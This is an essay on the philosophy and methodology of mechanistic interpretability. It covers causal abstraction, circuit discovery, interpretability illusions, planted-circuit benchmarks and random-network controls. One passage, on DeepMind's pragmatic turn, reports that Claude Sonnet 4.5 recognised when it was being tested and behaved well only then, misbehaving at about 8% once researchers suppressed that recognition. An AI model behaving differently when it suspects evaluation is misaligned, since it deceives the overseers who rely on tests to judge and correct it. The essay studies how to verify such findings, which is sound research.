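A linear map makes each new entry a weighted sum of the old ones, so it can't store a separate answer for every combination of inputs. This restriction makes the test somewhat informative again. In the largest Pythia model, scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end of training. Hypotheses can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for a variable that holds the carry in four-digit addition, using only rotations. Swaps gave the predicted answer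 in 1 of 64 new cases for one version of a model and 8 of 64 for another.

But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along directions in activation space, which is itself a hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that clearly store the symbols non-linearly. So the search for the carry may have failed because the models have no such variable, or because they store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Allowing more powerful maps would remove that doubt, but then a success would mean little. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

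*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), written a year later by several of the same researchers, showed that linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reasons. A layer may contain one direction that separates the inputs by some property, and another that changes the output when activations are shifted along it. A linear map can connect the two even if the network doesn't. The researchers trained such a map on a Pythia model to make the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of its verb, so that "the man" goes with "is" and "the woman" with "are". No competent model of English works like this, yet swapping the supposed variable strongly shifted the model's choice of verb.

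The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64 to get 91, the units digits produce a carry. If a variable holds that carry, swapping in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should turn 91 into 81. The trained map made such swaps work much of the time. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten. The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because the model may have compensated for the removal. Together, though, these results make it doubtful that the model uses this variable to add.

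### Which maps should count?

An obvious standard is that the map between the network's activations and the algorithm must be simple. During the training of the largest Pythia model, simpler and simpler maps became good enough, while the most complex one worked from the start. Training evidently organises the activations so that simple maps work. But researchers still have to decide how much complexity is too much, and they never settled that question for probes, the classifiers they train to read information out of activations.

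A better reason than simplicity to favour linear maps is that a network's next layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the current activations, so it can read a linearly stored variable in a single step. This shows that later layers could read the variable, but they may not. Linear fitting can also be too flexible to identify the right model. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers tried to identify which of several neural networks had generated a set of artificial human judgements. After linear fitting, they picked the right one less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements.

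In a different response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, because the map really does let someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that all such claims are explanatory. Their example is a circuit for the two-pair task. One gate compares the first pair, but its output isn't used, and a second gate computes the whole answer directly from all four items. Under a suitable translation, this circuit runs the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, although "changing the first comparison" means rewiring the second gate. Many people would say the circuit doesn't really run that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

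In their view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new circumstances. A child who has learned the general method for comparing pairs of shapes and faces, for example, should also be able to compare arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

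An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this standard. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly, and a linear one did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the two models without assuming anything about how they store information.

It is hard to decide which inputs are new enough. The test sentences in the main experiments were also new, and the untrained models passed. The map that linked gender to verbs also worked on sentences outside its training set. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, the test examines only a specified family of interventions. An average score can also hide the fact that a hypothesis is true of some inputs and false of others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026)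 partly remedies this by linking two inputs whenever swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looking for groups of linked inputs to identify where the hypothesis holds.

Whether later layers use a variable is probably the most direct standard, because it concerns what the network does when nobody is intervening. The gate whose result goes nowhere fails this standard, and the carry variable in Llama seems to fail it too. If removing a variable does no harm and nobody can find a backup that takes over, there is little reason to say that the network computes with it.

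The remaining triviality worry is narrower than Putnam's. Whether a swap gives 11, and whether removing a variable ruins the sums, are facts about the network that relabelling cannot change. But a high interchange score is weak evidence if researchers trained the map to produce it and checked nothing else. The analysis of modular addition is fairly safe from this worry because Nanda and colleagues did not train a map to fit their hypothesis, and they also tested the hypothesis with ablations. The worry is much more serious for language models, where researchers often start with a variable they expect to find and train a map to find it.

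## When several explanations pass the same tests

Researchers can avoid relying on trained maps by checking every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search, and almost always found more than one explanation.

### Every explanation of a small network

Their networks learned logic gates, which take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to break XOR down into simpler gates and say which neurons compute them. For example, XOR outputs 1 when OR outputs 1 (at least one input is 1) and AND outputs 0 (the inputs are not both 1).

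Researchers often find a circuit before asking what it does. To imitate this, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed every logic gate that fitted its activations, given some cut-off between activations that stand for 0 and those that stand for 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

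Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR, tried to place their steps in every group of neurons, and tested each placement with interchange interventions. Both algorithms had placements that passed every test, 159 in total, not counting those that were only narrower versions of others. Each step had to be assigned to particular neurons, so this result doesn't depend on the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

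As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping, the researchers' term for a placement that passes every swap and isn't a narrower version of another. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the researchers examined only the sparser circuits in these experiments.

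Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, presumably because they had less spare capacity. The count fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not beyond that. This gives some hope that large models, which learn a great many tasks, have fewer explanations for each. But Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

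Choosing the account with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anybody should dismiss an entirely different account because it uses one more neuron. Counting parts also can't decide between interpretations of the same circuit, since they all use the same neurons. In another XOR network, one of the twelve sparsest circuits had 24 interpretations. Even when one circuit is clearly the smallest that could do the job alone, it may not be the one that does it when the whole network is running.

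### Which of these accounts conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition excludes harmless cases, such as one explanation of single neurons and another of whole layers. But two explanations can meet the definition without contradicting each other.

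The circuit with 24 interpretations is a good example. In twelve of them, the first neuron computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and its neighbour computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. In the other twelve, the neurons have swapped gates. That sounds like a flat contradiction until one looks at the cut-offs, which imply that the first neuron has three levels of activation:

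| Inputs | Activation of the first neuron | Value with the cut-off at −0.003 | Value with the cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

The neighbouring neuron follows the same pattern. Each neuron therefore carries both distinctions, and a two-valued label leaves one out. A researcher could test which distinction the next layer relies on by moving one neuron from its top level to its middle level while holding the other fixed. The next layer may rely on both, in which case the question "NAND or NOR?" has no answer, although it is still true that each neuron has three levels.

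Some of the algorithms are also more alike than they look. The search matched this network with "not both, and at least one" and with "not (both or neither)". These are the same condition, because "at least one" is "neither" with yes and no swapped. Only four of the 56 candidate formulas passed the tests.

Each of the 85 circuits computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed. All 85 of those claims can be true together, just as several people may each be strong enough to lift a table alone. They conflict only if someone adds that the network relies on one circuit and not on the others. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers often imply this by writing "the circuit", but running a piece of the network on its own can't show that the network relies on that piece alone.

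They compare their result to a case in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting place. The Lagrangian formulation uses its velocity v, and the Hamiltonian formulation uses its momentum p:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

In Lagrangian mechanics, the weight follows the path for which small changes leave the total of L over time unchanged, to a first approximation. In Hamiltonian mechanics, H determines how fast position and momentum change, with position changing at the rate p/m and momentum at the rate −kx. Both lead to the same equation of motion, mass × acceleration = −kx, and the rule p = mv translates one into the other. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether the two formulations attribute the same structure to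 the world, but pushing the weight can't decide between them, because every push has the same result in both.

The clock and the pizza are different, because they have different implications for something that later researchers could measure. Two accounts of a network describe the same structure if every intervention described in one has a counterpart in the other with the same result. They are rivals if some intervention would have different results under the two accounts, even if nobody has carried it out yet.

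Philosophers call it contrastive underdetermination when the evidence fits several rival theories. It threatens realism most if the theories contradict each other and no possible experiment could decide between them. The XOR results don't establish that, since many of the accounts are rewordings of one another or could be true together. But nobody has sorted through all 45,000 accounts, and a substantial number may be real rivals that the usual tests fail to separate. Anyone who claims to have found the one explanation of a network would have to rule those out.

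### Many circuits in one language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models did a copying task in which each text contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth word. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and drew three samples for each.

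They used a program called ACDC, which goes through a model's internal connections one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with the signal from a text without the repetition. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC discards the connection. The remaining connections are the circuit.

The circuits differed a great deal, but most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common, but two from the same band had only 39%. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different means.

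The differences also had little effect on how the circuits performed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that ACDC had selected for only one band to the connections common to all bands, accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as accuracy on that band. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

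The connections in this shared core, which appeared in all five conditions, recovered only 14% to 71% of the performance, and least for the largest model. ACDC's method helps to explain this. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can discard one but must then keep the other, and small differences in the text may determine which one it discards. The resulting circuits differ even though they come from the same model with the same weights.

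Whole circuits didn't always transfer well. In the largest model, circuits extracted from common words got only 71.7% of the rarer words right, while circuits from rarer words got 92.1% of the common ones right. The researchers attribute this to the smaller size of the circuits from common words, which had fewer connections. When the task was making verbs agree with their subjects, the circuits again differed in structure and transferred broadly, but the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

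A test that finds no separate mechanisms is informative only if it would have detected any that existed. The researchers therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the text, and another meant it should ignore the text and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. In these models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although the method can't detect specialisation inside a single component.

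### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures do the same job. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished it from strict redundancy, where the parts are copies of each other. DNA, for example, has six different three-letter codes for the amino acid leucine. Discovering the second code gives a biologist no reason to doubt the first, and a complete account includes all six.

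The same goes for a network with two routes to one answer. An account of either route is true but incomplete, and would be false only if it included the claim that no other route exists. Realism about parts doesn't require each job to have only one part. Researchers can test for redundancy by disabling both routes together, as they would with two attention heads that do the same job.

Bayat Makou and colleagues are cautious about whether the Pythia models are degenerate. Circuits can vary because extraction is unstable, because many small sub-networks perform well enough, or because the model contains several independent routes. Their evidence directly supports the first two causes but is only consistent with the third.

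One of their measurements is evidence against complete spare routes. When they removed all the connections in any one circuit and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less, though an independent route should have kept working. The measurement isn't decisive, because removing hundreds or thousands of connections at once may have disrupted that route too. But it fits a model with one essential core and some interchangeable connections around it.

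### Explanation for a purpose

A pragmatist may find this sorting unnecessary. If several explanations predict a network's behaviour and let us control it, we could use the most convenient one and stop asking which is true.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave pragmatism about explanation its best-known form. He holds that an explanation answers a why-question, and that what the question means depends on which alternatives the asker has in mind. Someone who asks "Why did the model answer 'Paris'?" may want to know why it said "Paris" rather than "Berlin", in which case the answer concerns how the model uses the word "France". Or they may want to know why it said "Paris" rather than "a beautiful city", in which case the answer concerns what makes the model give a name.

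Van Fraassen argued that a shadow can sometimes explain a height. In his story, a man builds a tower exactly tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace, so the shadow explains the height through the builder's intention. The units of a concept bottleneck model can be explained in the same way, by what their designers intended them to do, but an induction head can't, because nobody planned it.

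Van Fraassen was not a realist, since he thought accepting a theory requires believing only its claims about observable things. But a realist can agree with him that an explanation depends on the question it answers. His point doesn't remove the XOR problem, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question the same throughout.

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025) that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three accounts for most of the reduction in loss that a large language model such as Llama gains from training. Yet the table predicts text less well than GPT-1, and no one would call it an explanation of Llama. At the other extreme, one could insist on explaining every bit of noise left over from training. Researchers have to choose a level of precision in between, which means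 deciding, for example, whether to explain a circuit that has memorised one much-quoted passage of fan fiction.

The XOR neuron with three levels supports this. If an explanation may use only two values, NAND and NOR fit equally well, but with three values a single description covers both. Precision also made a large difference in the Pythia models. Bayat Makou and colleagues first tested the strict core of the largest model by keeping only the core's own connections. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. Under this coarser test alone, the core would have seemed almost complete.

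Researchers choose the level of precision, but not the results it gives. Vaintrob suggests making a model worse in some way unrelated to the experiment, perhaps by adding noise to its weights or going back to an earlier stage of training, and checking whether the finding still holds. If it does, the researcher has "found a phenomenon". Physicists similarly heat hydrogen gas until its molecules break up, so that they can study the atoms alone.

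The most prominent pragmatists in the field are pragmatists for practical reasons. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented the change as a move to "proxy tasks", on which a method can measurably succeed or fail. Nanda had earlier led the analysis of modular addition, which is about as close to complete reverse engineering as anyone has come.

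Their main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in the company's tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They were able to do this without having worked out how the model recognises tests.

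This pragmatism is about what to work on and doesn't challenge realism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats correctly predicting the effect of an intervention as evidence that "your understanding is real". The team thinks that networks contain some legible structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that understanding the structure may be enough for many purposes. An instrumentalist would have no reason to distinguish the structure from the rules of thumb.

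### Steering through an unused path

The question of whether control is enough became practical in a dispute about distributed alignment search, a method that looks for directions in a network's activations that carry a given variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching such a direction can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't use that direction.

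Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. For an input x, its three middle units hold x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third passes the input on to the output. Suppose a researcher thinks the sum of the first two units carries the input, and patches that sum from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The patch raises the sum by 4 by raising each unit by 2.

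| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, sum of the first two units patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both patches turn the output into 5, so the output alone gives no reason to prefer the true account.

Makelov and colleagues found what looked like the same thing in GPT-2. Given a text in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, raised it slightly, by 8%. That is very odd if the layer normally passes on the order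 of the names.

Another possible reading is that the layer does carry the information, but along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in every layer of this type between two components that exchange information, and it would be strange if all those layers contained signals that exactly cancelled.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this an illusion. They regard it as a fact about the geometry of the network's activations that a good method should discover. They also criticise the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output, patches only what remains, and counts the direction as illusory if most of the effect disappears. In the copying network, the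 third unit is plainly the right answer, but patching it under this test gives only 1.8 instead of 5.

The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspect direction, so the wrong account does better than the right one. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales what remains to a standard length. In this network, rescaling brings both outputs back to 5, so the test still doesn't distinguish the directions.

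Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the suspect directions changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of such sentences right. They would call that a failure to find anything, and they have often obtained much higher scores elsewhere, including about 85% for a model called Alpaca. This weakens the evidence from GPT-2, but the objection doesn't apply to the copying network, where the patch works perfectly and the account is still wrong.

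Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once both sides say what they want from an explanation. The suspect direction succeeds if the aim is to predict and control the effects of patches, but not if the aim is to say how the network normally works. That is mostly right, but it concedes too much to the pragmatist account of the suspect direction, because the false account also fails as a practical guide when someone tries a different intervention. Someone who believed that the first two units carried the input would expect the network to stop copying if they were deleted, but it would copy as well as before.

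Checking for unusually large activations won't always detect such patches. The patch in the table moves the units by half the distance between the two ordinary runs, and *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a patch of this kind never moves them further than the full distance. In this example, though, comparing each unit with its usual range would reveal the problem, because no input gives the second unit a value of 2. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for evidence beyond the patch itself. They found another direction for the order of names, in the stream of information that passes between GPT-2's layers, and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model uses it.

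The patch in the copying network works because the second unit has a weight of 2, which it would have even if nobody had ever patched anything. Similarly, a pragmatist who reliably steers a model can't sensibly deny that something in the model responds to the steering. But they don't have to accept that the model uses it when nobody is steering, because someone can control a model well and still learn little about how it normally works.

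For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference affects what the result means. The DeepMind team considers the possibility that the subtracted direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and that changing these produced the 8%, though they doubt it. If this did happen, the researchers had just as much control over the model, but the 8% was an effect of their intervention and doesn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

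## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Makelov and colleagues could tell that one patch of the copying network was misleading because they had written the network themselves. Researchers don't have that advantage with a trained network, but they can first try a method on a system that somebody designed and compare the result with the design. Similarly, a cook can check a kitchen scale with a 500-gram weight and then trust its reading for a potato, even though nobody chose the potato's weight. The designer's intent is evidence about the method, but it is fallible because designers can be wrong about what they have built.

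### A chip that runs three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record and disturb every transistor, which no neuroscientist can do with every cell in a human brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

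Computer science students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add the numbers in these two registers" (small stores inside the chip), decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An arithmetic unit does the adding, using adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses would lead to anything like this account.

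The lesion study jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one, while jamming the rest made no difference.

Someone who found 186 brain cells like that might call some of them Donkey Kong cells. But these transistors do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. If only one game needs a transistor, the other two probably don't use the operation it performs while starting up, and a fourth game might. Donkey Kong won't start without its transistor, so the transistor even meets the first condition of Craver's test, but it is a mistake to infer what a part is for from a list of three behaviours.

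The other analyses also produced plausible results:

| Analysis | Result | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Comparing switching rates with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors closely follow brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting it |
| Inferring influence from the order of events | In Pitfall, the accumulator (a store for results) does not affect the registers | It does affect them |
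| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, although the chip as a whole was highly coordinated, and some regions had rhythmic activity. Neuroscientists find both patterns in brains and often treat them as clues to how brains compute, but the chip's rhythms are a by-product.

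One objection is that brains evolved and their cells are noisy and work in parallel, so a method could fail on a chip and still suit a brain. Jonas and Kording accept that this calls for caution, but they see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains, since the chip is smaller, has fewer kinds of parts and never behaves randomly. Their reply is a fair reason to ask defenders of the methods for evidence that they work on brains, but it doesn't show that the methods fail there.

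The experiments were also crude. The chip was only starting up games, which involves many operations at once. If it had repeated a single addition, the lesions would have picked out the parts that add. Someone who suspected the chip contained adders could also have looked for one. Jonas and Kording agree with both points, and say the most obvious thing that would have helped is better theories. Their results therefore count heavily against collecting data and hoping a mechanism will emerge, but much less against testing a definite hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition had both advantages the chip study lacked, because their network did only one thing and they had a specific procedure to test.

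### Networks with a planted algorithm

The compiler described in *Tracr* (2023) turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. One program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One component of the compiled network marks each x with a 1 and other letters with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. Those two components and the connections they use are the circuit, so a method that returns a different circuit is wrong.

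Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most compiled weights are zero and that the compiled networks have no superposition, the overlapping storage of more features than a network has neurons. They therefore trained new transformers to contain the compiled circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the compiled network and the new one, and penalised the new one whenever the results differed.

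This wasn't enough. Gupta and colleagues had trained the new networks to use the planned circuit, and the networks passed every swap, but components outside the circuit also affected the output. They then added a penalty for any change in output when they swapped an outside component, which largely solved the problem. Some outside components still mattered when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them. They concede that the planted circuits may be "not entirely true", though many researchers distrust zeroing activations as a test.

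The finished collection has 86 networks. On these networks, ACDC, the pruning program that Bayat Makou and colleagues used on the Pythia models, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which trains a mask that determines which parts of a network to keep. The two methods had performed about equally in earlier comparisons, which judged them against circuits that people had found by hand.

The most recent scores are from *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), which extended the benchmark and tested methods on 16 held-out networks. Its main measure is roughly the chance that a connection inside the true circuit scores higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The paper's own two methods had medians of 0.946 and 0.950. EAP-IG, an existing method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did slightly better.

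Even with these high scores, a method can rank many false connections above true ones, because a typical true circuit contains only 5.7% of a network's connections. In a network with 300 connections, 17 would be true and 283 false. With a score of 0.95, about 5% of the false connections, or 14, would rank above an average true one. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method to pick no more connections than the true circuit contains, a median of 53% of the picks by the first of their methods were correct, and it found 46% of the true connections. ACDC and EAP-IG did better on both counts. The ranking of the methods also depends on how finely one grades the scores, since ACDC comes first when every possible cut-off counts.

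Subnetwork probing produced circuits that preserved the networks' behaviour better than those of Tan and colleagues' first method, but it was no better at finding the planted connections. This matters because researchers can usually score only behaviour in an ordinary language model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes such models, rates circuits by how faithfully they reproduce the model's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Those gains may come from getting closer to the model's own mechanism, or only from finding sub-networks that can reproduce its behaviour.

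Bayat Makou and colleagues note that results on planted circuits may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. The planted networks are tiny and do one task each. The extra penalty also prevents backup routes, because it keeps anything outside the circuit from affecting the output. In naturally trained networks, other components often take over when one fails.

Méloux and colleagues describe a minimal network with a backup. Its input is 0 or 1, parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either part alone reproduces every output, and because the two are identical, a preference for smaller circuits can't decide between them. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which can't be predicted from the account with only B. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the account with only A, leaving only the true account, which includes both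 parts. In a large network, where a backup may work only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions to try.

Planted networks can also make a method look worse than it is. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, perhaps because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap. The small gradients may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their benchmark will also fail on the largest language models. That is plausible for most failures, but not for one caused by an oddity of the benchmark.

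### Networks that have learned nothing

The opposite check is to apply a method to a system with nothing to find. The dead salmon in the brain scanner was such a system, and the error was to run many tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on noise produce about fifty positive results. Méloux and colleagues deliberately repeated the mistake with BERT, after replacing all its weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found several activation patterns that seemed to track whether a review was favourable.

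The standard correction for multiple tests should remove those results, but other false findings survive it. When Méloux and colleagues trained probes on the real BERT, the probes identified favourable reviews much better than guessing would. So did probes on random versions. To compare them, the researchers made 100 random versions and calculated

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random versions)

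A trained layer that beats all 100 random ones gets a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. For film reviews, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random layers, and for parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Random layers scramble the words but preserve information about which ones are present, so a probe can still learn which words tend to appear in negative reviews.

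The comparison can also confirm a finding. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations for the place names. Activations from the model's first step already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random later layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained ones raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

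Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders, whose entries form a large learned dictionary. They compared Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights with copies whose weights were random but had the same average and spread. A language model described each dictionary entry based on examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict where else the entry would be active. In the larger models, these predictions were about as good for random networks as for trained ones, but in the smallest they were better for trained networks.

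When Heap and colleagues replaced each word in a network's input with fresh random noise, the predictions fell almost to chance. The measure therefore depends on something in the text that random weights preserve. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and multiplying by random numbers doesn't destroy that pattern.

Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. In random models, entries at every layer responded to only one or a few words.

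Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

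They then trained autoencoders on a real language model but forced the dictionary's directions to stay near random starting points. In one test, they tried to edit the model so that it placed Paris in Japan but still had Parisians speaking French. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 on such edits, and ordinary ones 0.72. However, training could still supply up to 36% of each direction's squared length in the restricted autoencoders. With completely fixed random directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The editing test can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones to some extent, but its score does not rise with learning beyond the 36% limit.

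### What a result on a random network refutes

Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe theirs as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders. The reason for this restraint is clear from the rule for updating on evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the structure is there ÷ chance if it isn't)

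Suppose a method gives high scores to 90% of networks with learned features and 85% of networks without. If a network is equally likely to have learned features or not, a high score raises the probability that it does from 50% to about 51%. If only 5% of networks without learned features scored high, the probability would rise to about 95%. So when random networks also score high, a high score is almost no evidence of learned structure, but the random networks' scores aren't evidence against that structure either. Training must have changed something, because trained models can continue a text and random ones can't, but whether the dictionary entries capture that change remains open.

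The parts found in a random network may also be real. If the activation along some direction varies with the word "the", anyone can measure that, and a description that reports it is true. Heap and colleagues allow that autoencoders may be faithfully describing the one simple thing a random network does, which is to pass on the structure of its input. Comparing trained networks with random ones therefore doesn't weaken a realist's claim that a part exists, but it does bear on the further claim that training produced the part. The untrained models that Sutter and colleagues aligned with an algorithm are a different case, because the trained map supplied what the network lacked.

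The comparison therefore has to suit the claim. To test whether training produced a part at all, researchers can compare the trained network with one whose weights are all random. To test what the later layers contribute, as with the place names, they should randomise only those layers.

Méloux and colleagues include such comparisons in a wider proposal to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how they measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error and, if several explanations did equally well, report them all. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred answer, since the proposal only requires them to disclose the choice.

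The paper favours pragmatism but points out that realists need the same discipline, because nobody can claim to have found the true algorithm until the evidence singles one out.

### What passing both checks would license

Suppose a method reliably finds planted mechanisms and finds none in random networks. If it then finds a mechanism in a trained network that nobody designed, that is good evidence that training produced a mechanism of the kind the method can detect. The designers of the test systems supplied the known answers, but the conclusion about the new network doesn't require anyone to have intended its parts. The finding doesn't show that the mechanism is the only one, or that researchers have labelled its parts correctly.

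A method's success on test systems supports using it on a new network only to the extent that the network resembles those systems. A scale checked only with weights of up to a kilogram may give the wrong weight for a sack of flour. The largest planted circuit in Tan and colleagues' 16 test cases has 66 connections, while circuits in language models can have thousands.

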